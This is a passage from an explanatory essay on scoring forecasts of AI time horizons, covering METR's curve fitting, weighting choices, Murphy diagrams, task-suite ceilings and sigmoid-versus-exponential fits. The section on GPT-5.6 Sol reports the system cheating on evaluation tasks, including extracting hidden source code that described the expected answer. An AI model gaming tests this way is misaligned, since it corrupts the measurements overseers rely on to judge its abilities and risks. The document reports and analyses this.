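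Joining two growth curves over time is harder. Suppose the growth model covers one year and predicts a horizon of 128 hours at the end, while the baseline starts at 16 hours and doubles every six months, reaching 64 hours after a year. If the completed forecast switches to the baseline's line at that point, the predicted horizon halves. If it instead continues from 128 hours at the baseline's growth rate, it reaches 256 hours after 18 months, where the baseline predicts 128, so an error made inside the range affects the score outside it. The second rule is still usually better, because nobody who expected 128 hours after a year would expect 64 the next day. But a modeller who can choose between the rules after seeing the results will continue from her own prediction if growth was fast and return to the baseline if it was slow.

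## Measuring fit at each level of capability

Even when two models answer the same questions, a single average can hide the levels at which one of them fails. Suppose a scorer has 45 forecasts of the time horizon from a growth model and 45 from a simple extrapolation. She groups them by the latest measured horizon on the day of the forecast, and takes the average squared error in doublings:

| Horizon on the day of the forecast | Forecasts | Growth model | Simple extrapolation |
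|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 hours | 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4–16 hours | 12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 16–64 hours | 3 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| All | 45 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The growth model has the lower average error because 42 of the 45 forecasts were made when the horizon was below 16 hours. Anyone who uses it now starts above 16 hours, where its error was two and a half times the baseline's. If the scorer gave the three levels equal weight, the growth model's average error would be 0.60 and the baseline's 0.37. Three forecasts are too few to show which model is better above 16 hours, but they are reason enough not to recommend the growth model for that range on the basis of its overall average.

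With AI time horizons, the same problem also arises one step earlier. Growth modellers fit a curve to measured horizons, and METR gets each horizon by fitting another curve to one system's successes and failures. If METR's curve fits badly at some task lengths, the modellers will treat its errors as data.

### From test results to a horizon

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

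log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes people a time t, and METR estimates h and β separately for each system. The same formula without logarithms is

odds of success = (h/t)^β

On a task of length h the odds of success are 1, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the odds to 4 gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β). The slope β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

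With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, values close to METR's March 2026 fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. The predicted success rate is 91% on 15-minute tasks, 66% on 4-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. Nobody could check the 30% figure on METR's task suite, because none of its tasks took longer than 30 hours.

METR picks the h and β that give the best logarithmic score on the system's results. That score heavily penalizes failures on supposedly easy tasks. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) showed how far this can distort the horizon by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

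The line's poor fit on tasks a few minutes long had added three hours to the 50% horizon. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a straight line can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures on short tasks made the line steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The 50% and 80% horizons are also less independent than they look, since both are calculated from the same two fitted parameters. In its January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) noted that a system's 80% horizon can fall when it does better on the long tasks it usually fails. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to estimate many more parameters.

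The March note tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. For Opus 4.6, the choice of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families used one slope for all systems, so it had fewer parameters than the original. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than information.

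### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian took this single-slope version as their baseline and relaxed its remaining assumption, that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their Model 1 is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

where α is the system's ability and f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can flatten or steepen but never fall. All 26 systems share the same f. METR had already tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and they didn't beat the baseline. Sharing the curve means that all the systems' results help to estimate its shape.

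Model 2 comes from item-response theory, which educational testers use to jointly estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions. Each task's difficulty is f(log t) plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. To predict success on a new one-hour task, the model averages over the difficulties that such a task might have.

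Model 2 also allows for the fact that repeated attempts by one system at one task tend to have the same result. If attempts were independent, as the baseline assumes, about 60% of these sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide far less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

Both models beat the baseline on all 12 measures of how well they predict results on held-out task families. Each measure combines one of three sets of weights with one of four scores: the logarithmic score, the Brier score, and two scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly.

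That result concerns the point estimates. The paper also gives 80% and 95% confidence intervals for each difference from the baseline, treating the 79 families as the independent units. For single AI systems, most of the 95% intervals include zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems. All 12 wins use the same test results, so they are much weaker evidence than wins on 12 separate data sets would be.

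The gains are concentrated in the middle of the capability range, especially in six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These systems are the most affected by the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI. A sloping line through that stretch predicts too much success at the short end and too little at the long end, and these errors can cancel when averaged over the whole stretch. Some of the six systems' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same results, so the correction makes little difference to extrapolations from the latest measurements.

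A flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with task length, can distort the shape of past growth. Suppose the stretch runs from 3 to 30 minutes, and difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling of task length inside it and by 1 unit per doubling outside it. Ability rises steadily by 3.3 units a year. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is about 3.3 doublings and takes five weeks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also about 3.3 doublings but takes a year. A growth curve fitted to these horizons would show a burst followed by a sharp slowdown, even though ability rose at the same pace throughout.

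Nguyen and Fithian accept as an empirical finding that horizons have grown exponentially with release date. They found that the abilities from Model 2, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. They chose the two rescaling constants to make the match as close as possible, but that alone wouldn't make the two series bend in the same places. METR's numbers may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than they track task length. A forecast of the published number can still be scored, but a claim that systems can now do tasks ten times as long needs more care.

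One way to avoid the problem is to forecast success at fixed task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian plot each system's estimated chance of success at several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. In their better-fitting model, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost coincide. A growth model that predicted these success rates would get a separate score at each length, so a flat stretch could not inflate apparent progress.

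### Weights decide which predictions matter

An average over tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. METR's task families contain between 1 and 20 tasks. If each task counts equally, a family of 20 has 20 times the weight of a family with only one, and the average describes performance on a task drawn at random from the suite. Weighting families equally instead describes performance on a randomly chosen kind of task. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, which gives the family of 20 about 4.5 times the weight of the single-task family.

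None of these weightings is correct in general. Someone who wants to predict results on METR's suite should probably weight tasks equally, while someone interested in predicting results on new kinds of software work has better reason to weight families equally. Nguyen and Fithian used all three, so their conclusion doesn't depend on which purpose a reader has.

Growth forecasts involve the same choice. Suppose companies release ten notable systems while the horizon goes from 4 hours to 8, and only two while it goes from 8 to 16. Counting each system equally gives the first doubling five times the weight of the second, only because more systems came out then. Counting each month equally gives more weight to whichever doubling took longer. If the forecast is meant to hold across a range of levels, weighting each doubling equally is usually the better default. If a decision depends on one level,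 such as a safety rule that takes effect at 64 hours, the scorer should give more weight to forecasts near that level. She has to announce the weights in advance, because otherwise she could choose weights that make either model in the opening table win.

### Murphy diagrams

The choice of score can also determine which model ranks higher. Suppose an AI system completes 75 of 100 tasks. One model had forecast a 60% chance of success on every task, and another had forecast 90%. Both have an average Brier score of 0.21, but the first has a better average logarithmic score, 0.61 compared with 0.65, where lower is better.

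A Murphy diagram shows where such differences come from. A manager might hand a task to the AI system whenever the forecast chance of success is above some threshold q. She loses q if the system then fails, and 1 − q if she keeps a task that the system would have completed. At a threshold of 80%, she loses 0.8 for a failure and 0.2 for a missed opportunity, so handing over the task is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. The Murphy diagram plots her average loss for every threshold from 0 to 1.

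In the example, the two models lead to the same decisions at thresholds below 60% or above 90%. If the manager's threshold is between 60% and 75%, she does better with the 90% forecasts, because she hands over every task and most of them succeed. She does better with the 60% forecasts, which lead her to keep the tasks, if her threshold is between 75% and 90%.

Every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a mixture of these losses with non-negative weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally and is exactly twice the area under the Murphy curve. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. A model whose curve is lower at every threshold therefore does better under every proper score. If two models' curves cross, which model does better depends on the score.

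Nguyen and Fithian's diagram weights task families equally. For thresholds above 40%, they found that the baseline was nearly dominated, meaning it did worse than their models almost everywhere. This strongly supports their models but does not show that they beat the baseline under every proper score.

The diagram also lets a scorer test a published horizon against results on new tasks without knowing the rest of the curve. The loss at a threshold of 50% depends only on the 50% horizon, because the manager hands over exactly the tasks shorter than that horizon. Each failure on a shorter task adds half a point to the loss, and so does each success on a longer one. Losses at a single threshold are noisy, so Nguyen and Fithian averaged them over thresholds from 45% to 55% for the 50% horizon, and from 75% to 85% for the 80% horizon.

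Growth modellers can use the diagram for any set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the horizon will pass certain levels by certain dates. They would need many questions, because with only a few, the curves cross by chance.

### Checking a growth model level by level

Before looking at the results, the scorer should divide the model's range into levels, preferably each spanning the same number of doublings. Each forecast belongs to the level containing the latest horizon measured when the forecast was made. Grouping forecasts by the horizon that eventually occurred would reward exaggeration, as in the forecaster's dilemma. The scorer can safely group tasks by length, because METR sets a task's human time without looking at how AI systems perform on it.

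The number of observations at each level limits how precisely fit can be measured there. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks with estimated lengths of 1 to 4 hours, the range the leading systems were in during 2025. The post objects to drawing large conclusions from that year's horizons. If a system's true success rate in that range is 50%, a test on 14 independent tasks has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 26 percentage points. Repeating the tasks hardly reduces this margin if the system nearly always gets the same result on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

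METR estimated in its January post that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains. Almost all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Overlapping forecasts of the same rise in the horizon shouldn't count as separate observations. A level with only two or three independent results should be rated "unknown", even if the average error is small.

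Where there are enough results, the scorer compares the growth model's error with the baseline's at each level. She should calculate the difference on each question, then put an interval around the average difference. Overlapping intervals around the two separate averages can mislead her, because both models may miss for the same reason. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable. The intervals are very wide, so the complaint is partly right. But METR points out that systems tend to succeed on the same tasks, which makes comparisons between two systems somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

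Calibration also needs checking at each level. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 40 questions and 32 of the outcomes fall inside them, so she looks well calibrated overall. If all 20 outcomes at low levels fell inside but only 12 of the 20 at high levels did, her intervals were too wide at low levels and too narrow at high ones. Users of the forecast would have had too much confidence in its predictions about the most capable systems.

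The signs of successive errors show whether a curve has the wrong shape, which is most useful near the edges of the range. The 1960 population formula's errors in 1975, 1990 and 2000 average almost zero, but they run from too low to too high because the curve rose too fast. Random measurement errors would change sign without a pattern. If the errors near the top of a range are all positive and growing, the scorer has evidence against the curve before the average error becomes large. Three errors with the same sign are weak evidence on their own, however, because three independent errors share a sign a quarter of the time.

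### Where METR's tasks run out

METR (2026) introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January. It has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but only 5 of those have measured human times, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. METR's warning about values above 16 hours appeared in May, on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. At that level, most tasks in the suite are shorter than the horizon, and very few longer ones are left to show where the success rate drops below half.

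Errors at this edge probably raise the 50% horizons of the most capable systems. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimated human times are within a factor of 4 of the truth. It has probably overestimated the tasks with the longest estimates most, just as the pupils with the highest marks in an exam probably had some luck. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

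A correction in the other direction accounts for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. ErnestScribbler found that it raises horizons by 28–47%. He couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and correcting them could change the doubling time as well as the level. METR raised a similar worry in its January post. Most of the long tasks lack measured times, so a consistent error in the estimates could have made the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

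METR's revision of March 2026 corrected an error that varied with capability level. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong systems, which pass most of the tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. Weak systems' horizons tended to come out too short, so growth between weak and strong systems was exaggerated. The effect was small, since the largest correction, 20%, is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at a doubling time of four months. But averaging the error across all systems could have hidden it, because the errors partly cancel.

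A few tasks can matter more than the whole revision. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. The fall came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the system is simply good at optimisation problems. The outcome used to score a growth forecast would have been more than two-thirds higher on the full suite than on the private tasks.

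### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a reliable value. The system cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
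|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings higher. A forecaster who started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and expected a doubling in four months would have forecast 24 hours for June. That is one doubling too high by the first method and about three and a half doublings too low by the third. METR says none of the three is a robust measurement.

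Discarding the attempts in which the system cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. The cheating thus determined which tasks remained, and the interval widened until its upper end was almost 900 times its lower end.

GPT-5.6 Sol provides very little evidence about any growth curve. If a forecaster specifies METR's standard method in advance, the official outcome is a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but it would be odd to reject a growth model because of a number that METR doesn't trust. The scorer could instead record only that the horizon was above 5 hours, but almost every forecast would score well against such a wide range.

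METR still concluded that the system's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading systems. It based this partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk from one system, but a scorer can't use the conclusion to confirm the trend, because the conclusion partly rests on that trend.

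### A limit of the tests or a limit of growth

When a test runs out of difficult questions, accuracy levels off near 100%, which looks like a slowdown, but the estimated time horizon can jump, which looks like explosive growth. If a system passed every task in the suite, its results would set no upper limit on its horizon, and even a few successes on the longest tasks can move the estimate by days or weeks. A modeller who expected hyperbolic growth might mistake that jump for the predicted rise towards infinity.

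Results at each level can help distinguish a suite that is running out of hard tasks from a slowdown in growth itself. If the suite is running out of hard tasks, success is close to 100% on all but the longest tasks, the intervals widen, and the horizon becomes sensitive to minor choices in the analysis. All of this happened to METR's suite during 2026. If growth itself is slowing, success rates should stop rising on tasks that the suite can still measure well. For instance, success on 4-hour tasks might stay at 60% from one generation of systems to the next in a suite with plenty of 4-hour tasks.

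A second instrument can help to separate them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

These success rates are far enough from 0 and 100% that neither end of the scale distorts them much. They rose by similar amounts in both bands during the months when METR's suite became unreliable, which suggests that METR's problem was with its tests and that progress on multi-hour tasks continued. However, OpenAI is measuring its own products, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. The average for each band also hides large differences between kinds of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training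 run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Tests can have a floor as well as a ceiling. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, researchers asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting designs useful. A score of zero shows that the systems aren't yet good at the task, but not whether they are improving, because a system halfway to a useful design scores the same as one that has made no progress.

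METR has responded to the ceiling partly by using other kinds of tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

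The longer tasks that METR added in November raise the upper limit of the scale, but they also create a join between two parts of it. Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks that assume a straight line won't detect unusually flat or steep difficulty beyond the join. If growth in the horizon suddenly speeds up or slows down where the new tasks begin, those tasks are an obvious possible cause.

The scorer can check whether a new version of the task suite has changed the scale by running the same systems on both versions. Suppose the old version gives two systems horizons of 4 and 16 hours, while the new version gives them 4 and 8. The second system is two doublings ahead on the old scale and one on the new, although neither system has changed. A growth model fitted to the old values would seem to forecast too much growth when a third system is scored on the new suite. It would be fairer to refit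 the model to new-suite scores for the systems that existed when the forecaster made her prediction, using the formula and fitting rule she published then. The scorer would then compare the refitted model's forecast with the third system's result. The scorer should also publish the original forecast's error, so that readers can see how much of the miss came from the change of scale.

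## Curves fitted to AI time horizons and how they forecast

In mid-2025, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 80% time horizons. One has the same form as the AI 2027 curve, with each doubling taking a fixed percentage less time than the last. In the other, the number of doublings per year rises steadily:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(Bt + At²)

Each curve has three constants, and they fit the data almost equally well. Both pass through 9.5 minutes in early 2025. On the first, the next doubling takes 0.3855 years and each later one takes 8.38% less time. On the second, A is 0.1 and B is 2.17. Those constants give the following horizons:

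| Years from early 2025 | Shrinking doubling times | Steadily rising doubling rate |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −3 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| −1 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 5 | Infinite since year 4.6 | 1,650 hours |

Over the six years before 2025, the curves differ by at most about 15%. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon, while the other gives a horizon that titotal describes as a few months.

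### Why the past can't choose between them

At the middle of the data, in early 2022, both curves are doubling about 1.5 times a year, and that rate is rising by 0.2 doublings per year each year. Because the curves have the same level, slope and curvature at that point, they separate only through higher-order terms. The largest of these grows with the cube of the distance from that point. It accounts for a gap of about a quarter of a doubling three years away and more than four doublings eight years away, by which time the remaining terms have taken the first curve to infinity.

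A short run of data can measure a curve's level and slope, and perhaps its bend, but the date when the curve reaches infinity depends on the rest of its shape. titotal counted only 11 data points and agreed with METR's decision not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

Another year of data would barely have helped to tell the two curves apart, because after a year they differ by only half a doubling. METR found in its March 2026 note that the choice of fitting method alone could move Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a full doubling, twice that difference.

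*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds the same problem with a model that estimates task difficulty and the growth of ability together. It compares four shapes for the growth of ability, where a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. These are the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches two levels:

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
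| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The four shapes predicted left-out observations about equally well. But each prediction used all the other observations, including results from later systems, so this check tests how well a curve fills gaps in past data, while the curves differ mostly in their forecasts.

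### Estimating a ceiling before the bend

The ceiling of a logistic curve is even harder to estimate. Far below the ceiling K, the logistic formula is almost the same as

y = K·e^(−rm) × e^(rt)

where r is the early growth rate and m is the date of the inflection point. The ceiling and the inflection date appear only in the combination K·e^(−rm). A modeller can double the ceiling, move the inflection one doubling time later and leave the early part of the curve unchanged.

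The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point. METR's confidence intervals for single systems often extend a factor of two in both directions, so a modeller could hardly detect the gap from one measurement, even at the inflection point. The modeller needs measurements of several systems beyond that point, or some other reason to believe in a particular ceiling.

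titotal showed what happens without either. The second forecasting method in AI 2027 involved extrapolating scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, along a logistic curve. The forecasters took 1.5 as the score of the best human and simply assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fitted curve had already nearly reached it. He didn't believe this result. His argument was that data alone can seldom locate a logistic ceiling until growth has clearly passed the inflection.

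Later systems kept improving. METR's suite includes four RE-Bench tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates from 0 to 50%. METR reports rates of 86% to 100% on the same four for Opus 4.6. METR counts passes and failures, whereas titotal fitted raw scores, so the comparison can't show where the ceiling is, but it suggests that systems hadn't reached it in mid-2025.

The AI 2027 forecasters tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 and found that the forecast hardly changed. titotal pointed out that all of these are above 1.5, the score whose date they were trying to predict. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach it. He also found that the simulation didn't use the extrapolation at all, because the forecasters had entered their own dates for reaching 1.5.

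### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data did not support exponential growth. METR had fitted a sigmoid in its original paper and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the 50% horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

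Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.37 on those 15 systems, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

Ge and colleagues were cautious about this result. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared error in minutes, the measure they reported, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared error in logarithms. This gave the sigmoid an advantage. Both errors were also in-sample. They thought continued exponential growth was plausible, and they wanted to show that forecasts of it were fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

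They also built a composite model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic capability and a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time, with estimated inflections in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing until the last inflection and then levels off. Growth can look exponential for years because a new technology takes over as the gains from an old one run out. On this view, exponential growth will end unless there are more breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether more will come.

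The composite had an error of 203.69 minutes squared, but it has more parameters than METR's exponential, and they say this comparison isn't rigorous either. One of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a version in which base and reasoning both grow exponentially. Setting γ₂ to zero turns that version into a plain exponential, so it would have fitted at least as well as METR's curve if both had minimised the same error. Its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve. They had fitted the composite to results on individual tasks and then scored it in minutes.

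The composite would also be hard to refute. If growth continued, a defender could say that a third technology had arrived and add another sigmoid. To prevent this, anyone proposing it would have to say in advance what counts as a new technology and how to recognise one without looking at the time horizon.

### How minutes and doublings change the winner

The paper doesn't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but the inflection date gives a good estimate, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the original suite, TH1, METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. A horizon of about 105 minutes at the inflection in early June implies a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

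Refitting both curves to the 15 horizons gives errors close to the published ones, which is enough to see where the errors come from. The figures below are approximate:

| System | Measured | Exponential | Sigmoid | Exponential's miss | Sigmoid's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 0.5 doublings | 14 doublings |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 0.3 doublings | 4 doublings |
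| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 93 minutes | 134 minutes | 0.6 doublings | Under 0.1 doublings |

The sigmoid's value for GPT-2's time horizon is off by a factor of more than ten thousand, but this adds almost nothing to its squared error in minutes because the fitted and measured horizons are both close to zero. The exponential's value for GPT-5 is off by less than one doubling, but this adds about 2,000 squared minutes to its error. Four systems from April to November 2025 account for over 90% of the exponential's squared error in minutes.

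When errors are measured in logarithms, the ranking reverses by a wide margin. Most of the error comes from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, each of which the sigmoid misses by more than five doublings. To match the steep rise of the 2025 systems, the sigmoid has to double about every three months in its early years, so it falls far too fast when extended back in time.

A logarithmic score counts the sigmoid's errors over a period that may not matter to someone forecasting 2026, while a score in minutes gives almost no weight to data from before 2024. If Ge and colleagues had claimed that their curve was valid only from late 2024, its behaviour in 2019 would have been irrelevant, but they would have had only about eight systems from which to estimate three constants.

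### The next systems

The first test was available before the preprint came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, to its tracker on 19 December 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the model's TH1 horizon as 289 minutes. The 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes the sigmoid's ceiling, so this result alone was weak evidence against it.

METR measured later systems on the larger TH1.1 suite. The table uses the sigmoid's ceiling, which slightly favors the sigmoid because the fitted curve was still just below that value. The exponential is METR's fit to the whole period since 2019, and it doubles about every 196 days.

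| System and suite | METR's estimate | Sigmoid | Exponential | Sigmoid's miss | Exponential's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (TH1) | 289 minutes | 210 | 135 | 79 minutes, 0.5 doublings | 154 minutes, 1.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (TH1.1) | 719 minutes | 210 | 175 | 509 minutes, 1.8 doublings | 544 minutes, 2.0 doublings |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, March 2026 (TH1.1) | At least 960 minutes | 210 | 200 | At least 750 minutes, 2.2 doublings | At least 760 minutes, 2.3 doublings |

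Both curves were far too low. The sigmoid was slightly closer, whether errors are measured in minutes or in doublings. For the last two systems, though, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the reconstructed curves. The composite did no better on Opus 4.6, since its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. For Mythos Preview, the scorer can use only the lower limit of 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

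The switch to the TH1.1 task suite doesn't explain why Opus 4.6's horizon exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling. The switch raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase METR reports. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's private tasks alone was 431 minutes, and dividing that by 1.55 still leaves 278 minutes, well above the ceiling.

The exponential had the wrong doubling time, which a modeller can re-estimate. METR's January post put the TH1 doubling time since 2024 at 109 days. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, that rate gives about 285 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is still 1.3 doublings too low but better than either curve in the table. The sigmoid's ceiling was too low, and no later result can bring the record horizon back below 210 minutes. Even at its original rate, the exponential should be more accurate than the sigmoid from here, because it reaches about 460 minutes by November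 2026 while the sigmoid stays flat.

People who followed the recent trend closely were also surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits forecasts made on 14 January for all of 2026. By February, those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

### Alexander's account and Lindy's Law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He reproduced a chart that plots the next system released against the fitted sigmoid. He concluded that every exponential eventually bends, but not necessarily at the moment someone analyses it. Second place went to forecasters who repeatedly expected solar installation to level off, and third to United Nations projections in which falling birth rates soon flatten.

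Alexander is right about the sigmoid, but METR's long-run exponential missed the same system by at least as much. His list contains only bends that people predicted too early. Someone could as easily list exponentials that people extrapolated for too long. Either list is weak evidence of how often each mistake occurs, because its examples were chosen after the outcomes were known.

For trends that nobody understands well, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, which says a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years will last at least x more with probability T/(T + x). If we date the AI trend from 2019, it is seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

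A forecast from Lindy's Law depends heavily on the starting date, so the forecaster has to decide when the trend last changed. If the current trend began with the first reasoning system, OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024, it was 20 months old when Astral Codex Ten published the essay. The same formula then gives it about a 55% chance of ending within two years.

Ge and colleagues wrote in the preprint that checking which models forecast well as more data arrived was critical. The conference version, *Position*, keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Data since February contradict their sigmoid but support their complaint that forecasts based on METR's data were fragile.

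### Epoch AI's expanding-window test

Epoch AI published a more rigorous comparison in April 2026 to test whether AI progress had accelerated. Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it.

Epoch used four measures of capability. Two were its own capabilities index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For each measure, it fitted eight curves by least squares:

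| Curve | How the measure grows |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | At a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Along one line for reasoning systems and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | Along one line, or two that meet at a break chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | With slight acceleration, y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | With steady acceleration |
| Power law | In proportion to a power of time greater than 1 |
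| Exponential | By a constant factor in equal times |
| Hyperbolic | To infinity at a finite date, y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and Epoch constrained the last five so that they couldn't slow down. The test could therefore show acceleration, but not whether a sigmoid would have forecast better.

The first fit for METR's measure used data up to January 2024, when each curve had at least four or five points, and each later fit added one observation. At each step Epoch calculated the root mean square error for the next system and for all systems within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use the six-month period as the main test, so it couldn't pick the period that favoured a particular curve.

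Companies sometimes release several systems in a month and then none for a while, which can look like a change in the speed of progress. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting systems, and another used the main numbered releases of three companies. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by repeating the last record until the next one or by drawing a straight line between them. Epoch's main conclusions held for all four.

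Epoch also checked whether the winner depended on a few observations. It dropped each observation in turn or, for daily data, each block of 10% of the days, and ranked the curves again each time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch describes this method as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

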